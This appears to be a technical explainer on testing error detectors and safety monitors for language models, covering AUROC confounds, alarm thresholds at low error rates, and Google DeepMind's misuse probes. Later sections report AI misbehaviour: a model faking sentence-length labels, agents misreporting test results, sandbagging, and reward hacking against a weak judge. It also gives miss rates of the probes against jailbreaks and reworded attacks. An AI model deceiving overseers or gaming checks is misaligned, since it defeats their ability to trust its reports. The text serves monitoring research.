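An indicator for a language model should also beat a predictor that never sees the answer. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) built such a predictor by scoring each of 192,315 solutions to mathematics problems by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 according to how often the model's other attempts at the same problem had succeeded. Most problems had only one other attempt. Although the score used nothing from the solution itself, it separated right solutions from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.873. Published probes for this kind of prediction have AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.95, so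 some may detect little more than how hard the problem is.

Bulut splits the right-wrong pairs behind the AUROC by whether both answers are to the same question:

pooled AUROC = λ × (AUROC within questions) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between questions)

Here λ is the share of pairs in which both answers are to the same question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine answers to the first question are right, and all ten get a confidence score of 1. One answer to the second is right, and all ten get 0. Of the 100 right-wrong pairs, 18 are within a question (λ = 0.18), where every score is tied and the AUROC is 0.5. The AUROC for the other 82 pairs is 0.988, so the pooled AUROC is 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90. Despite this high AUROC, the confidence scores would not help in choosing among the ten answers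 to either question.

If a test has only one answer per question, λ is 0, and the AUROC can't show whether the indicator detects anything about the answer. An engineer should sample several answers to each question and also compute the AUROC separately for each question that has both right and wrong answers. Bulut did this with a close copy of a published probe that uses the hidden states of a solution's first four tokens. The AUROC fell from 0.849 over all problems to 0.496 within problems.

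Four tokens may be too early. Zhou and colleagues found that a model's token certainty reflects the question's difficulty from early in the response, but reflects whether the answer is right more weakly and mostly near the end. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a probe ranked answers to the same question well above chance, but less well than it ranked answers overall. Counting how often each answer appeared among ten samples worked about as well as the probe.

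Comparing answers to the same question can mislead too. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested a probe on answers cut off after 48 tokens, before they had stated a result. The probe ranked 76% of pairs correctly when the wrong answer went on to state its result sooner than the right one (185 pairs), but only 52% of the other 52 pairs. The probe may therefore have detected how soon an answer would finish rather than whether it was right.

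Another baseline is a probe on a different model's activations. In *Masked by Consensus*, such probes did as well as probes on the model's own activations for two of three models on factual questions and for all three on mathematics.

### Holding out whole datasets

Engineers usually split a dataset at random into training and test questions. Because both parts come from the same source, an indicator can do well by learning features that only this source has. A more informative test is to train on all but one dataset, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each dataset. *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026) used this procedure to test Azaria and Mitchell's hidden-state network, often called SAPLMA. The network scored 74 out of 100 on trivia but only 56 on general-knowledge exams, using a measure that balances missed errors against false alarms. Averaging the scores across datasets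 would have hidden the weak result.

*TriLens* (2026) measures how much detectors' performance drops on a new dataset by training them on one of four datasets at a time and testing them on all four. SAPLMA's average AUROC was 0.778 on the dataset it was trained on and 0.678 on the others. The average for the paper's own method, which measures uncertainty at every layer of the model, fell less, from 0.907 to 0.848.

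Some datasets contain clues to which statements are true. For example, if people wrote the false statements and copied the true ones from an encyclopedia, a detector could learn the difference in style. *PARALLAX* (2026) compared 22 detectors with a control that uses only the text. On datasets of pre-written answers, methods that used such clues had AUROCs of 0.85 to 1.00, which fell to near chance when the clues were removed. On RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on retrieved documents, all 22 detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

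### Reporting the errors that an alarm misses

A monitor runs at a single threshold, while AUROC averages over every possible threshold. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested monitors for language-model agents. One had an AUROC of 0.957 but missed 36% of the cases it was supposed to catch when its threshold was set to keep false alarms below 5%, and 26% when the limit was 10%. A test report should therefore give the share of errors missed at a stated false-alarm rate, with the threshold chosen on separate data. For high-stakes uses, *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) suggests a false-alarm rate as low as 1%.

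The false-alarm rate of a monitor that scores text as the model writes it should be measured per answer, not per token. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the false-alarm risk as the probability that the monitor raises an alarm at any point in a harmless text. If each token has a 0.1% chance of triggering a false alarm, independently of the others, a harmless 500-token answer has a 39% chance of triggering at least one.

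### Probes, sampling and self-evaluation on one benchmark

Most developers test their detectors on their own choice of models and questions, so their results are hard to compare. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 detectors on the same answers from four open models. Their 17 datasets covered question answering, summaries, mathematics, science, code, tool use and reading comprehension in several languages. The next table gives the AUROCs of eight of the detectors, averaged over all the datasets.

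| Indicator | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen 8B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Perplexity of the answer | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Contradiction between samples (SelfCheckGPT) | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
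| Hidden-state network (SAPLMA) | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| MIND (hidden-state network) | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

The two hidden-state networks were the most dependable. Asking a model to grade its answer as correct or incorrect (self-evaluation) worked better than asking it for a number between 0 and 1 (stated confidence). Using a model's activations did not always help. On the smallest Llama model, the eight methods that used activations had an average AUROC of 0.66, the same average as the five that used only token probabilities.

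Results also varied by task. For the Llama 8B model, SAPLMA's AUROC was 0.93 on tool use but 0.67 on summaries. Some of these differences are uncertain because the test sets were small. One code dataset had only 33 test answers, and the 95% confidence interval for SAPLMA's AUROC there was 0.56 to 0.94.

The sampling methods were by far the slowest. In a separate timing test, semantic entropy took 444 seconds for 100 examples, compared with less than 5 seconds for perplexity or SAPLMA. Semantic entropy also did much worse than in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, where its average AUROC was 0.790. Li and colleagues drew five samples instead of ten and used a different model to compare the samples' meanings, which may explain part of the gap.

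The comparison gives the trained probes an advantage, because Li and colleagues trained them afresh on one part of each dataset and tested them on another part of it. SAPLMA lost 0.10 when the dataset changed in the *TriLens* experiment, and a loss of that size here would erase its lead over self-evaluation on all four models. Each question also had only one scored answer, so λ was 0 and much of the probes' success may come from recognising hard questions.

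The figures also depend on GPT-4o-mini, which labelled the answers by comparing them with reference answers. The evaluation treats any wrong labels as correct. Li and colleagues also used the test data to decide whether a high or a low score should count as a warning, so no AUROC could fall below 0.5. In use, an engineer has to make that choice in advance, and if it is wrong for new data, the detector does worse than chance.

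### What a threshold means when errors are rare

Suppose an indicator catches 80% of errors and raises a false alarm on 5% of correct outputs. Whether its alarms are worth checking depends on how often the main output is wrong.

| Per 10,000 outputs | 20% wrong | 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 1,600 | 80 |
| Errors missed | 400 | 20 |
| False alarms | 400 | 495 |
| **Alarms that are right** | 1,600/2,000 = 80% | 80/575 = 14% |
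| Review time, at 5 minutes per alarm | 167 hours | 48 hours |
| **Review time per error caught** | 6 minutes | 36 minutes |

In general, if a share π of outputs is wrong, the share of alarms that are right is

π × c / [π × c + (1 − π) × f]

where c is the share of errors caught and f is the false-alarm rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses this formula to judge language-model monitors at realistic rates of misbehaviour.

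When 1% of outputs are wrong, reviewers who check outputs at random would find one error every 500 minutes. Checking only flagged outputs, 14% of which are wrong, would make them about 14 times as productive. The gain is only fourfold when 20% of outputs are wrong. At the 1% error rate, reviewers would also see six false alarms for every real error and may stop paying attention.

Better models make this problem worse because they make fewer errors. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna answered examination questions in Spanish and English. A doctor checking every answer with a probability below 0.90 would have reviewed 37 Spanish answers to find three errors, and 45 English answers to find four. GPT-6 Luna made so few errors that the researchers couldn't estimate how well its probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones.

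Which detector is better can also depend on how rare errors are. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared a single detector of AI-generated images with a combination of several. If 1% of images were AI-generated, 57% of the single detector's alarms would be correct, but only 13% of the combination's, because the combination raised false alarms 9.4 times as often.

A threshold that suits one error rate may not suit another. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), a threshold of 0.5 was nearly ideal on test data in which 35% of the answers contained hallucinations, but it worked much worse for two models whose hallucination rate was near 10%. An engineer should estimate the error rate in actual use before choosing a threshold.

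### Adding a second, more expensive check

An indicator that takes little compute can decide which outputs get a check that takes more, such as a larger model that searches for evidence. Suppose the second check catches 90% of the errors it receives and wrongly rejects 5% of the right outputs. With 1% of outputs wrong, it runs on the 575 flagged outputs instead of all 10,000. It rejects 72 of the 80 errors and about 25 of the 495 right outputs among them, so about 74% of its rejections are correct. Reviewers then have about 97 outputs to check instead of 575, and the whole system catches 72% of the errors.

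This calculation assumes that the second check is no more likely to reject correct outputs that the first check flagged by mistake than other correct outputs. If both checks react to unusual wording, they will tend to make the same mistakes. If the second check rejected half of the wrongly flagged outputs instead of 5%, only 23% of the remaining alarms would be right. As with disagreement between heads, the second check is most useful if it relies on different evidence from the first.

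Acting on an alarm also has downsides. *RESCUE* (2026) studied alarms for robot controllers and calculated how many false alarms a monitor could raise before acting on its alarms did more harm than good. One monitor caught 88% of failures, but its false-alarm rate was 7.25%, and acting on its alarms would have been a net benefit only if that rate were below 1.01%.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

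*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes research at Google DeepMind that shaped misuse monitors now running in public versions of Gemini. The probes use the model's hidden states on a user's prompt to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, so the results don't show how well a probe would find wrong answers. But the engineering problems are similar, including rare targets, new kinds of input and limited compute for each request.

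The researchers worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on several kinds of input that differed from this training data. Some were prompts of about 900,000 tokens, in which a harmful request might sit among whole codebases. Others were known jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety training) and attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

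The next table compares three probes with a separate call to Gemini 2.5 Flash that asks whether the prompt is harmful.

| | Average of linear scores | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
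| **Missed attacks** | | | | |
| Short prompts | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long prompts | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The simplest probe scores every token and takes the average, so a short harmful request has almost no effect on the score of a very long prompt. If 100 of 900,000 tokens score 10 and the rest score −1, the average is still about −1. The attention probe gives more weight to suspicious tokens, but in such a long prompt the harmless ones still outweighed them. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average, so harmless tokens elsewhere in the prompt don't lower the score.

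Taking a maximum risks more false alarms on longer prompts, because they give the probe more chances to raise one. One of the other designs caught all the long attacks but also flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times the computing resources.

Attacks are very rare, so Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack when they chose thresholds. Even so, if one short prompt in 10,000 were an attack and the rest were ordinary, only about 1.3% of the selected probe's alarms would be correct.

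The probe is more than 10,000 times cheaper than asking a language model about each prompt. In a combined system, the probe decides the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This system made fewer weighted errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, and passing on about 8% of prompts reduced the errors further. However, these estimates are too uncertain to settle the ranking of the best systems.

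None of the methods came close to stopping determined attackers. A person seeking help with a cyberattack can keep rewording the request until the monitor misses it, whereas ordinary mistakes don't change to avoid detection.

### When the main output is deliberately wrong

Most error indicators rely on signs that the model is uncertain or that its features are poor, but a model that deliberately misreports something may be quite certain and have accurate features. For example, a coding agent's hidden states may encode that a test failed while the agent reports that it passed. The agent's token probabilities can still be high, and several sampled reports can agree.

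Accurate features could make deliberate errors easier to expose, since an auxiliary output that accurately reflects them would contradict the main one. Kramár and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which linear probes detected deceptive intent. But there is no reason to expect a probe trained only on unintentional mistakes to detect deliberate ones, and examples of real deception are hard to collect and label.

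OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train such an auxiliary output. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers, a system message prompts it to write a confession, which lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and mentions any uncertainties. The confession comes from the same backbone and head as the answer. A separate model rewards the confession only for honesty, and that reward never affects the reward for the answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting to a violation.

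In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote sentences of other lengths and put "(12)" or "(18)" after them to make them look right. It then wrote in its confession that it had not followed the instruction.

The model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases, averaged over tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. This appears to be a share of all answers, not just of those that broke an instruction. The share of violations that went unconfessed would then be about 9% if half of the answers broke an instruction, but 44% if only a tenth did. The 4.4% therefore can't be compared directly with the miss rates of other indicators.

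The failures came mostly from confusion, such as when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. Confessions are therefore weakest on ordinary errors, which the other indicators were designed to detect. They should work best when the model's internal features already encode what went wrong.

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect honest confessions to earn more reward than false ones. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task honestly and a 50% chance of tricking the judge, so cheating earns more reward. In the confession, a false denial might also trick the judge half the time, but an admission with evidence is easy to check and may be accepted more often. This argument is weaker when the model can hide a problem that the judge doesn't know how to look for. Checking a report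 that nothing went wrong can be as hard as checking the original answer.

Barak and colleagues found that a newer training run made the model more likely to admit bad behaviour clearly and had little effect when there was nothing to admit. Results seemed to get worse on tests of sandbagging, in which a model does badly on purpose. In most of those cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to avoid the consequences of a high score.

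Barak and colleagues also compared confessions with the model's written reasoning as evidence for a monitor. The reasoning was more useful in many tests, but these tests mostly measured whether a hint had influenced the answer, which a confession isn't designed to report. A confession also covers only the kinds of problem the model is asked about, while written reasoning can reveal problems nobody anticipated. The same weights produce the answer and the confession, with access to the same activations, but the researchers don't yet know how much this access helps.

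### Training against an indicator

If developers reward a model for low error scores, it can learn either to make fewer errors or to make errors the indicator misses. In the second case, the score stops being informative. When OpenAI trained a model against a weak judge, the model's accuracy according to that judge rose while its true accuracy fell.

Confessions became more accurate during the same experiment even though the same weak judge scored them, presumably because admissions were easy to check. But the model was rewarded for reporting violations honestly. Rewarding it for having nothing to confess would recreate the original problem.

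Training Ridder and colleagues' detection head also changed its language model, but the loss rewarded correct detection rather than low scores. Developers who want to use an indicator for monitoring should leave its score out of the model's reward. They should also be careful about using it to choose between versions of a model, because repeated selection can favour versions whose errors it misses.

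### Keeping the indicator up to date

A probe is fitted to a model's hidden state, and further training can change what that state encodes. After every update, an engineer should run the new model on a stored set of questions, label its answers, and test the old indicator on them. If the indicator still ranks errors well but raises too many alarms, a new threshold is enough. If the ranking has got worse, the engineer needs to refit the probe on the new model's mistakes. Methods based on sampled answers have no weights to refit, but their thresholds may need to change, for example if the new model gives more consistent answers.

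Another option is to put the probe on a separate observer model that reads the finished text. *Grounding Probes* tests this design and reports that an observer with 3 billion parameters did almost as well as larger ones. Updating the main model doesn't change the observer's activations for a given text, so the probe can stay the same. The probe still needs to be tested again after an update, because the new model may make different mistakes.

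The inputs can also change while the model stays the same, so the engineer needs fresh labelled samples even between updates. Labelling only the flagged outputs shows how many alarms are right but doesn't reveal missed errors. In the example with 1% of outputs wrong, the 9,425 unflagged outputs contain 20 errors. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged outputs would contain about two of them, and about one time in nine it would contain none. Sampling more heavily just below the threshold finds more, but the engineer then needs to correct for the uneven sampling when estimating the total number of missed errors.

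Estimating the share of errors an indicator catches takes many labels when errors are rare. With 100 known errors and a true catch rate of 80%, the standard error is 4 percentage points, so a fall to 60% would be clear. Finding 100 errors by random sampling takes about 500 labels if 20% of outputs are wrong, but about 10,000 if 1% are.

The share of alarms that are correct can fall even when the indicator works as well as before. In the worked example, this share drops from 80% to 14% only because errors become rarer. The indicator still catches 80% of errors and flags 5% of correct outputs. The score has become worse at predicting errors if the indicator catches fewer of them at the same false-alarm rate, or if its AUROC falls on fresh samples from the same kind of task.

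A monitor that updates automatically can miss more errors if its updates treat errors as normal. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tested a robot monitor that keeps learning in use, with a target of 10% false alarms. When the monitor adjusted its threshold after every attempt, including failed ones, it had a false-alarm rate of 0.5% but flagged only 29% of failures. When it adjusted the threshold only after successful attempts, it had a false-alarm rate of 8.2% and flagged 94% of failures. This was possible because the monitor received the outcome of each attempt afterwards. With a language model, it is rarely obvious afterwards that an answer was wrong, so someone has to label a sample of answers before the monitor can safely update itself in the same way.
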